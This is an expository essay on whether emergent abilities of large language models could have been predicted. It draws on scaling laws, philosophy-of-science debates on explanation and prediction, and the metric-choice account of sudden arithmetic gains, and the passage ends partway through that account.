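# Emergent abilities of language models: explained afterwards, not predicted beforehand

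## Language models, scale and what "emergent" means

Emergent abilities are abilities that large language models have and smaller models of the same kind lack. The term came into use in machine learning around 2021 and 2022. By then, companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had trained models far larger than any before. Some of these models could add three-digit numbers, unscramble words or answer exam questions, all tasks on which smaller models scored close to zero or no better than chance. Few people had forecast this, even though models improved overall very regularly with size. Researchers soon proposed explanations, and have since argued about how valuable these explanations are if nobody could have used them to predict the abilities.

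### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of "the cat jumped on the", which considerably narrows what can follow. Training needs no human labels, because the correct next token is already in the text. The parameters start as random numbers, and nobody programs in rules of grammar or arithmetic. At each step, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

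Researchers usually measure a language model's success by its loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the average, one given a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6, and one the model was certain of contributes nothing, so a lower loss is better. Researchers compute the loss on text they kept out of training, because a model could do well on its training text by memorising it.

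Scale is the size of a training run. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the number of computing operations (C, in FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that running one token through a model takes about 2N operations and computing the adjustments to the model's parameters takes about 4N more, so a whole run takes roughly C = 6ND operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which by this formula corresponds to about 300 billion training tokens.

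### Fitting a scaling law and extending it

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and plotted the loss against each measure of scale. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to straight lines, which indicates a power law. With ample data, the loss was about (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and this small proportional improvement recurred over about six orders of magnitude.

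Taken literally, this formula lets the loss fall towards zero, which cannot happen because text is never wholly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), used a form with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having only D tokens. To fit the law, researchers train many relatively small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss, and use a computer to search for the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that bring the formula closest to all the recorded losses. To extrapolate, they put the N and D of a much larger planned run into the same formula and calculate the predicted loss.

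The losses of large models can be predicted accurately from those of smaller ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on 245 runs from the DeepMind project. A power law fitted to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of 23 larger models with an average error of 1.34%, and a more flexible curve reduced the error to 0.79%.

Forecasts from a scaling law become riskier the further they extrapolate. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that any error in the exponent compounds with each further factor of ten. If the true exponent for compute is 0.055 and the fit gave 0.050, the loss above the floor is about 1% lower than forecast after a tenfold extrapolation, and over 3% lower after a thousandfold one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that forecasts from DeepMind's formula got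 worse as the gap in compute widened. The training settings for the small runs also need to be chosen carefully. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no law at all, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A scaling law can therefore be used to predict only loss, for models trained in much the same way, over a limited extrapolation.

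### Why the loss does not settle the tasks

Most users want to know whether a model can translate a contract or fix a program, not what its loss is. Researchers test such abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, from arithmetic to questions in Persian. Testers commonly put a few worked examples in the prompt before the test item, without training the model further.

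The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any single task makes up a tiny part of that text, so a model can gain a skill without a visible change in the loss curve. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a larger model raises the probability it gives to such answers from one in a thousand to near certainty. The model now adds reliably, and its loss on those tokens has dropped by 6.9, but this lowers its overall loss by only 0.00007. Doubling the parameters of a model whose loss is 2 lowers the loss by about 0.1, more than a thousand times as much.

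*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the quantization model, a hypothesis that networks learn separate skills abruptly, one after another, and that many of these steps add up to a smooth loss curve. If that is right, a smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden abilities. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes, much as an economy's steady growth doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

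Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. But researchers have to test one of these models to learn what those abilities are. The paper also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, was an early and full statement of the contrast. It compared loss to a seasonal average, which is steady, and a specific ability to the weather on a given day, which varies widely. It gave three examples. GPT-3 models went from getting almost no three-digit additions right to getting most of them right. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters, while the 280-billion-parameter version reached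 60%. Google's program-writing models went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after barely improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The Google jump is modest in absolute terms, and the Gopher comparison leaves a wide gap between the sizes. The team did not claim to know when or why such jumps happen.

They also pointed out that a language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to try the right prompt. Fitting curves to test results can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject.

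### The 2022 definition and its two claims

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that most later work uses: an ability is emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present ..." On a plot of score against scale, scores for such an ability stay flat near the level of random guessing, then rise well above it past some threshold. The paper collects dozens of examples. The table lists a few, with the scale at which each ability first appeared in the models surveyed (LaMDA and PaLM are Google models).

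| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after extra training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
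| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The highest threshold is about 28,000 times the lowest in compute. The threshold for a given ability can also change. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA performed near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, less than half the size of either, did better than chance. They suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this.

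CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though both matter to the paper's argument. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the two properties their current names, sharpness and unpredictability, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Sharpness means the ability goes from absent to present almost at once as scale increases. Unpredictability means nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens.

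Wei and colleagues inferred that because an emergent ability is missing in small models, nobody can predict it by extrapolating their performance. This holds for forecasts that extend the trend in small models' scores, since a flat trend predicts no jump. It leaves open whether someone could have forecast the jump from something else, such as a different measurement on the same small models or a theory of how the ability arises.

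A made-up benchmark shows that a jump can be both sharp and predictable. The benchmark gives a model a score of 1 if its loss is below 2.2, and 0 otherwise. By the 2020 power law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that Kaplan and colleagues trained, has a loss of about 2.3 and scores 0. The same law predicts that the loss crosses 2.2 at about 2.7 billion parameters, where the score jumps from 0 to 1. Anyone with the fitted curve could have predicted this size in advance, but only roughly, because a 1% error in the loss moves the crossing by about 14%.

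A change in ability can also be surprising without being sudden. On some tasks larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores fall at first and then recover, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in explaining why extrapolation is hard. Such a U-shaped curve can be smooth throughout, but a researcher who had seen only the falling half would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling.

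It is also hard to establish that a rise is sharp. Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni, in *Position* (2023), object that the common model sizes were 13 billion, 70 billion and over 150 billion parameters, so an apparent jump may be a gradual rise that nobody measured in between. They also discuss a reply from Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, who argued that even if the rises are smooth, some tasks can be forecast from models a thousand times smaller, while for others even models half the size are no help. Rogers and Luccioni answer that this comparison is uneven, because the thousandfold forecast came from the developers of GPT-4, who knew the test beforehand and had worked to make its results predictable, whereas nobody had planned for the BIG-Bench tasks. Their objection weakens the claim that some abilities are unpredictable by nature, but it does not show that anyone could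 have forecast the BIG-Bench results.

### Other senses of "emergent"

Some researchers call an ability emergent when nobody explicitly trained the model for it. This is difficult to verify. Rogers and Luccioni argue in *Position* that one would have to show that the model could not have learned the ability from its training text, and that no one has a method for tracing a model's outputs back to evidence in so much text. For example, ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves are less remarkable given how many chess transcripts the web contains.

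Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who study complex systems, argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* for reserving the word "emergence" for a change in a system's internal organisation that permits a simpler description of it. Their standard example is a fluid, whose behaviour can be predicted from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. A sudden jump in performance is neither necessary for this kind of emergence nor enough to establish it, since a computer program that runs only once its last piece is in place also improves abruptly. Establishing it would take evidence from inside the network. The paper discusses OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues stop short of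 calling this emergence, because another study describes the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model uses it to choose moves is weak.

In their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the same standard and say that most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue have not been tested against it. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, is more willing to class these abilities with emergent phenomena in physics and biology. Philosophers also have older accounts of emergence that bear on explanation itself.

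The 2022 sense of "emergent" is the most relevant to prediction, and within it unpredictability matters more than sharpness. Forecasters can be wrong about gradual changes as well as sudden ones, for instance if they expect performance to decline and it slowly recovers instead. Internal reorganisation is relevant as a possible explanation. If an ability appears when a particular mechanism forms inside the network, one can ask whether anybody could have predicted when that mechanism would form.

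Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as loss falls. The weak hypothesis could turn out false, but they argue that the strong one could not, because its defenders do not say which abilities will appear or when. The explanations that followed each surprise do concern particular abilities, so we can ask the harder question of whether someone who had the explanation beforehand, knowing only what was knowable then, could have predicted the ability and the scale at which it would appear.

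## Whether an explanation must also be able to predict

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether an explanation must also be able to predict. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) argued that anyone who can fully explain an event could have predicted it, given the same information earlier. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas, 2009) recounts that most philosophers had given up this view by the late 1960s. But some of the objections to it barely weaken the demand for prediction.

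### The 1948 model

One of the paper's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines statements about particular circumstances, such as that the tube is glass and holds mercury, with general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will fall and then rise.

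In this model an explanation is an argument, and its conclusion is a sentence describing the event:

C1, C2, …, Ck (particular circumstances)
L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)
Therefore E (the event)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement to be explained, E, must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the derivation needs. They must be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle. Finally, they must be true. If strong evidence for them were enough, an account could be a correct explanation until new evidence counted against it, whereas we would normally say that it had never been correct.

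None of these conditions depends on whether E has happened yet. The same argument is an explanation if we find the laws and circumstances after learning that E has happened, and a prediction if we use them to derive E beforehand. The paper therefore calls an explanation fully adequate only if its premises, "if taken account of in time, could have served as a basis for predicting" the event. The claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical form is called the symmetry thesis.

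Many everyday explanations fail this test. Someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, since the statement contains no law and leaves out most of the relevant circumstances. Hempel and Oppenheim regard such explanations as incomplete, though they may still help guide research.

The words "if taken account of in time" make the thesis conditional. It does not require that anyone made the prediction or even knew the premises. An event can surprise everyone and still have an adequate explanation, as long as someone who knew the premises could have predicted it. The condition also covers premises about the future, and even the best scientific predictions rest on some assumption of this kind. Hempel points out in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that astronomers who calculate where Mars will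 be next month assume that no unexpected comet will hit it before then.

In the same essay he divided the symmetry thesis into two claims: that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, and that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. He defended the first and left the second open. His defence relied on the principle that an acceptable answer to why something happened must give us good reason to expect it, if not with certainty then with reasonable probability. This principle is broader than the deductive model and allowed for statistical laws, which the 1948 paper had set aside.

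### Emergence as a limit of current theory

The second part of the 1948 paper applies the same reasoning to emergence. Some philosophers held that water's transparency is emergent, because nobody could have predicted it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. They said water's weight is not emergent, because it is the sum of the weights of its parts. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that whether a property is emergent has no definite answer until we say what the parts are, which of their properties we may use, and which theory we may apply to them.

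The choice of parts matters because the volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of the volumes of its molecules. The choice of properties matters too. One property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. If we may use properties like this, water's transparency follows trivially, and nothing is ever emergent. The paper credits this point to Kurt Grelling.

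Whether a property can be predicted depends most on the choice of theory. For example, a solution of sarcolactic acid rotates polarised light. Its molecule contains one carbon atom bonded to four different atoms or groups, and there is a law that molecules with one such atom have this effect. A chemist who knows the structure and the law can predict the rotation. For a chemist whose theory lacks the law, the rotation is emergent. Emergence in this sense depends on how much we know at a given time, so a property may stop being emergent as we learn more.

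An opponent could reply that some laws cannot be discovered until someone has observed the phenomenon itself. The philosopher C. D. Broad held that one has to study samples of silver chloride to learn its chemical properties. Hempel and Oppenheim answered that in 1871 the chemist Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict an unknown one, germanium, and correctly described several of its properties. Chemists discovered it in 1886.

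The 1948 paper also reports a definition by the philosopher Paul Henle that is closer to how people now use the word "emergent". Under this definition, a phenomenon is emergent if nobody could use the theories accepted at the time to predict it from the data available before it occurred. The 2022 claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolation is likewise relative to particular data, the scores of small models, and to a particular theory, that the trend in those scores continues.

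### Predictions that explain nothing

The claim that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation is the easier half to refute. Salmon's history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, collects the standard counterexamples. A sharp drop in a barometer reading lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the moon's position and phase without knowing why the moon and tides were correlated.

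Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example is a bigger problem for the 1948 model. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow's length is h / tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The height of the pole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the shadow. But we can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This derivation uses the same law and has true premises, so it meets all four conditions, yet hardly anyone would say that a pole is ten metres high because of its shadow. The obvious difference is that the pole causes the shadow, and the model has no requirement about causes.

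Hempel considered the small white spots inside the cheeks that are an early symptom of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain the fever. Hempel suggested that we may be reluctant to call them an explanation because we doubt that measles always follows them. A local injection of the virus, for example, might produce the spots alone. In that case there is no law, and his model already excludes the explanation. This may work for measles, but it doesn't help with the flagpole, where nobody doubts the law.

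Some predictions seem to need no law. Salmon imagines trying many figs from one tree, finding them all tasteless, and warning a friend who is about to eat another. The warning is reasonable, but the earlier figs don't explain why this one has no taste. Sailors could predict the tides without knowing their cause, and a scaling law can similarly forecast a model's loss accurately without explaining why loss falls that way, so a successful forecast doesn't show that the forecaster understands what is going on.

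### Paresis and improbable outcomes

In 1959, the philosopher Michael Scriven published the best-known objection to the claim that an explanation must also be able to predict. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, a late form of the disease. If someone asks why a patient has paresis, it seems right to answer that he had untreated syphilis. But only about 25% of untreated patients develop paresis, according to Salmon, so a doctor who had seen this patient earlier should have predicted that he would not get it. The explanation appears to be good, yet it would have led to a wrong prediction.

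Hempel replied that syphilis does not explain paresis by itself, because it so rarely leads to paresis. Syphilis is only a necessary condition. If necessary conditions were enough, we could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by saying that he had bought a ticket. On this view, a full explanation would add whatever distinguishes the patients who develop paresis from those who don't.

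The disagreement is partly about which question the doctor is answering. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), discusses Bas van Fraassen's proposal that every why-question asks why one thing happened rather than some alternative. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than grocers, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anyone. Similarly, syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when his healthy neighbour does not, but not why he has it when another patient with untreated syphilis does not. A doctor would need to know the latter to predict paresis confidently.

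Salmon thinks no counterexample is possible for deductive explanations, because the conclusion follows from the premises. He considers paresis a serious problem, but only once we count statistical explanations as well. In Hempel's statistical model, the premises include a statistical law and must make the event highly probable. Hempel's main example is a patient who recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin, as most such patients do.

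In this model, unlike the deductive one, true premises can support opposite conclusions. Some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin, and if the patient has one of these, a second argument with true premises makes his quick recovery very improbable. To solve this problem, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* requires an explanation to use the most specific relevant information available at the time. Whether a statistical explanation is acceptable therefore depends on what people know when they give it, and much the same is true of a forecast.

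Richard Jeffrey in 1969 and Wesley Salmon in 1970 went further and rejected the demand for high probability because, as Kitcher reports, there seem to be good explanations of improbable events. Suppose a coin is biased to land heads nine times in ten, and nothing else about a toss affects the result. We can explain why it landed heads by describing the coin and the toss. The same description is just as complete when the coin lands tails, so it would be odd to say that we understand the heads but not the tails.

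According to Salmon, an explanation must cite something that made a difference to whether the event occurred. One of his examples is a man who takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes these pills becomes pregnant, so the result follows from a general truth, but the pills made no difference. Syphilis does make a difference to paresis, since it raises the probability of paresis from zero to about a quarter.

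An explanation that doesn't make its outcome highly probable can still support predictions. A doctor who knows the 25% figure can't say whether a particular patient will develop paresis, but can say beforehand that the probability is 25% and that about 25 in every 100 such patients will develop it, which other doctors can check. Hempel made a related point against N. R. Hanson, who argued that quantum theory completely explains a single radioactive emission afterwards but could never have predicted it. Hempel replied that laws that give only a probability before the emission also give only a probability after it.

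An explanation allows a prediction if someone could have known its premises beforehand and the outcome follows from them, either with certainty or with a stated probability, which may be low.

### Premises that only the outcome reveals

Scriven had another objection, which is more damaging for anyone who wants to use explanations to predict. When a man kills his unfaithful wife, we explain the murder by his intense jealousy. People may have known beforehand that he was jealous, but only the murder showed that he was jealous enough to kill. Similarly, when a bridge collapses, investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage, and they find signs of metal fatigue. Because the bridge collapsed, they can conclude that the fatigue was severe enough to bring it down, which they could not have concluded the day before.

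Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, meaning that the event is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the premises. He argued that they are not circular. Someone who asks why the bridge fell already knows that it fell, so the investigators aren't trying to prove that. The evidence can also be strong. Astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of certain elements in its atmosphere, and the lines may be their only direct evidence of those elements. That evidence is very strong if established theory implies that the lines appear only when the elements are there.

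He replied to Scriven that the symmetry thesis is conditional. Anyone who had known how severe the fatigue was could have predicted the collapse, and the thesis remains true even if nobody knew. The ignorance may also be temporary. Some people develop skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation and others do not, so a full explanation has to mention the patient's sensitivity as well as the radiation. If the only test of sensitivity is to wait and see who gets cancer, the explanation cannot be used to predict who will get it. Once researchers find an independent test, they can use the same explanation to make predictions.

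This reply is logically sound, but it makes the thesis very easy to satisfy. We can complete almost any explanation by adding that the cause was strong enough to produce the effect, and the event then follows. Someone could explain a language model's new ability by saying that the model had become large enough to have it. That would meet the conditional test but would have been useless to a forecaster. Forecasting depends on whether anyone could have established the crucial premise without waiting for the outcome. For the bridge, that depends on whether engineers could measure metal fatigue and knew how much of it a bridge can bear.

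Stephen Toulmin observed that many scientists think Darwin's theory explains a great deal, though none has used it to predict a new species. Hempel replied that people confuse the story of evolution with the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story that dinosaurs appeared and later died out describes these events but doesn't explain them. The theory doesn't explain why those particular dinosaurs came into existence. It may help explain why they died out, but only with many further hypotheses about their environment and competitors. If these hypotheses were specific enough to make extinction probable, someone who had them at the time could have predicted it.

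Accepting this reply means accepting that evolutionary theory explains fewer particular events than its admirers often suppose. Salmon was not fully satisfied with the reply. He considered evolutionary biology a statistical theory, and thought Scriven's version of the objection remained a serious problem for a model that requires high probability.

### New predictions in place of the old one

Douglas gives up the symmetry thesis because she thinks it is too strict to require an explanation to predict the same event it explains. In her view, a scientific explanation has to help people make new predictions that they can use to test it. They don't have to deduce these predictions, and may reach them by analogy or by working out how a mechanism would behave in a slightly different setting. A prediction can also be about the past, as long as the person making it doesn't yet know the answer.

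Evolutionary theory does well by this standard. It implies, for example, that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and biologists can use it to predict roughly how similar the genes of different species should be. Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots does badly, because either we can't use it to predict which other animals should have spots, or the predictions we get quickly turn out to be wrong.

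A seventeenth-century episode that Hempel recounts for another purpose shows how this can work. Galileo was puzzled that pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet. His pupil Torricelli proposed that air has weight, and that its pressure on the surface of the well pushes water up the pipe until the weight of the column balances it. This explained a fact that was already known. But mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so if the theory was right, air should support a column of mercury only 34/14, or about 2.4, feet high. Torricelli tested this and found it was true. The theory also implied that the column should be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air above it. A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and the column shortened as he climbed.

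Douglas sees her proposal as recovering something Hempel once believed. The 1948 paper has a paragraph arguing that explanation is important because of its power to predict, and Hempel left it out when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

Her standard is more lenient than symmetry about the original surprise but stricter about later predictions. It leaves open how closely those predictions must relate to what people wanted to know. Geologists can explain earthquakes by the movement of plates in the earth's crust, and they can use this to predict where earthquakes will be common, but not the date of the next large one. An explanation can therefore yield many correct predictions without answering the question that matters most to people in those places.

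### Why fitting known facts is weaker evidence

Torricelli devised his theory to fit the known limit on pumps, so it accommodated that fact, but it predicted the height of the mercury. Most people feel that the prediction supports the theory more strongly. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among those who shared this view. Scientists' standards of honesty reflect the same view. *State of the field*, a 2013 review, describes a hypothetical researcher who announces as a prediction something she has already observed, and suggests that we object because she is claiming more support for her theory than she has.

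Others have replied that timing is logically irrelevant, because whether a theory implies an observation doesn't depend on when the observation was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this reply to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Keynes argued that prediction seems special because a person who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the theory stronger. If the theory was only a lucky guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

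The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Maher that supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one. Her first 99 turn out to be right, and her prediction for the hundredth is also heads. Both people now have the same theory about the 100 tosses and the same evidence for it, yet we should trust the second person far more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2^99 (about one in 6 × 10^29), so she almost certainly has some reliable method, while the first person has given us no reason to think that he has one.

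We can reconcile the two sides if prediction matters as a sign of something else, which in the coin case is a reliable method. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting a theory to the accidents of the data. Suppose measurement error scatters ten measurements around a straight line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and misses most of the points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it does so by bending to follow the errors, so it will usually do worse than the line on the eleventh measurement. If a theory correctly predicts data that its author did not use, that is evidence that the author did not overfit.

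When overfitting is not a danger, data can be excellent evidence for a hypothesis that we chose to fit them. The philosopher Colin Howson imagined an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Suppose we draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. We conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. Although we chose this figure to fit the draws, they support it very well, because we had only one number to estimate and a lot of data to estimate it from.

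A fact that was already known can also test a theory. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein's theory of relativity accounted for it, but the philosopher Elie Zahar argued that it still supports the theory because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. It is often hard to establish what a scientist used, however, and a researcher may shape a theory around a known result without noticing. Douglas accepts Peter Lipton's argument that the real advantage of prediction is that people can't adjust a theory, even unconsciously, to fit a result they don't yet have.

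Knowing the result also affects how we judge explanations. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely, given the description, than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Douglas discusses the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that much of our sense of understanding comes from this bias. Once we know how something turned out, we settle on a story about why it happened and become overconfident in it, though we might never have come up with that story beforehand.

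Hempel and Oppenheim make a similar point with an example from the sociologist Edgar Zilsel about a town that has suffered heavy bombing for a long time. If we hear that the townspeople's morale collapsed, we find this easy to understand, but we would find it just as easy to understand if we heard that they had become defiant. Since we would feel that we understood either outcome, the feeling is no evidence that we have found the cause.

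### Four questions to ask of an explanation

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when someone explains a language model's new ability after it has appeared.

1. *Could anyone have known the premises beforehand?* It doesn't matter whether anybody did. A measurement that researchers could have made on smaller models counts, even if nobody thought to make it. A fact that they could have learned only by examining the model that already had the ability does not.

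2. *Do the premises imply that the ability would appear?* Many explanations show only that it could. If an account describes how a network might come to do arithmetic, but would fit equally well with the network never doing so, it removes some of the mystery without giving a forecaster anything to say. A stated probability is enough to pass.

3. *Do they say at what scale or training step?* A forecast that an ability will appear eventually can't be refuted, any more than the strong scaling hypothesis can. A forecast that it will appear between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP can turn out to be wrong. It is also far more useful to someone deciding whether to begin a training run of that size.

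4. *Do they exclude outcomes that rival explanations allow?* Suppose one account permits only a sudden rise in scores and another permits only a gradual one. Researchers can then train models of intermediate size and find out which account is wrong. If both accounts are compatible with either kind of rise, the scores can't favour one over the other, however well each of them seems to fit.

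## Arithmetic and the explanation by choice of metric

Arithmetic was one of the first abilities that researchers described as emergent. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues published a simple mathematical explanation, arguing that the models had improved smoothly and that the apparent jump came from the metric and from tests with too few questions. This metric-choice account is more precise than most explanations, which makes it easier to work out what someone could have predicted with it.

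### The rise in scores

One BIG-Bench task consists of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues plotted the scores of GPT-3 and LaMDA models on this task against training compute. Scores for both families stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 (the 13-billion-parameter model) and about 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA (the 68-billion-parameter model).

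Knowing how much training compute GPT-3 needed before its arithmetic scores rose would not have let anyone predict when LaMDA's would rise. A LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, almost exactly as much as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but still scored near zero.

It is also unclear how sudden the rise was. For three-digit addition alone, Berti and colleagues give GPT-3's scores as 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Most of the improvement came between the last two sizes, which differ thirteenfold, and there was no GPT-3 model between them to test. Other arithmetic tasks in BIG-Bench showed no jump. Wei and colleagues sorted the whole benchmark by hand and listed several sets of simple arithmetic questions among the tasks that improve smoothly.

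### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The metric for the arithmetic task was exact match, which scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the right answer and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one wrong digit gets the same score as nonsense.

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the assumption that a model's loss on the tokens of the answer falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows. As an illustration they use a power law with two constants, c and α:

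loss per token = (c/N)^α

This formula has no floor. That is reasonable for arithmetic, because a sum has only one right answer and a good enough model could be certain of it. Undoing the logarithm in the loss recovers p, the probability that the model gives to the right token:

p = e^(−loss per token)

As the loss falls towards 0, p rises smoothly towards 1. To score a point, the model has to get every token of the answer right. If the answer has L tokens, and a mistake in one token makes mistakes in the others neither more nor less likely, then

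exact match ≈ p^L

A different metric gives a different curve for the same model. Token edit distance is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for five-token answers.

| Probability of each right token (p) | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
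|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

From the first row to the second, and again from the second to the third, p rises by 0.3 and the expected number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5. Exact match gains only three percentage points in the first step but about 30 in the second. With longer answers, exact match stays near zero up to a higher p. For ten tokens, p values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 give exact matches of about 0.1%, 11% and 60%, respectively.

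A small test makes the flat stretch look even flatter. On a test with 50 questions, the lowest score above zero is 2%. A model whose true exact-match rate is 3% has about a one in five chance of scoring zero, and a model whose true rate is 0.03% will almost certainly score zero. Researchers would need about 31,000 questions to expect ten right answers from the second model. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution, since a test can't show differences smaller than one divided by its number of questions. They add that researchers had tested few large models, which leaves gaps on the right of the plot, where the score climbs fastest.

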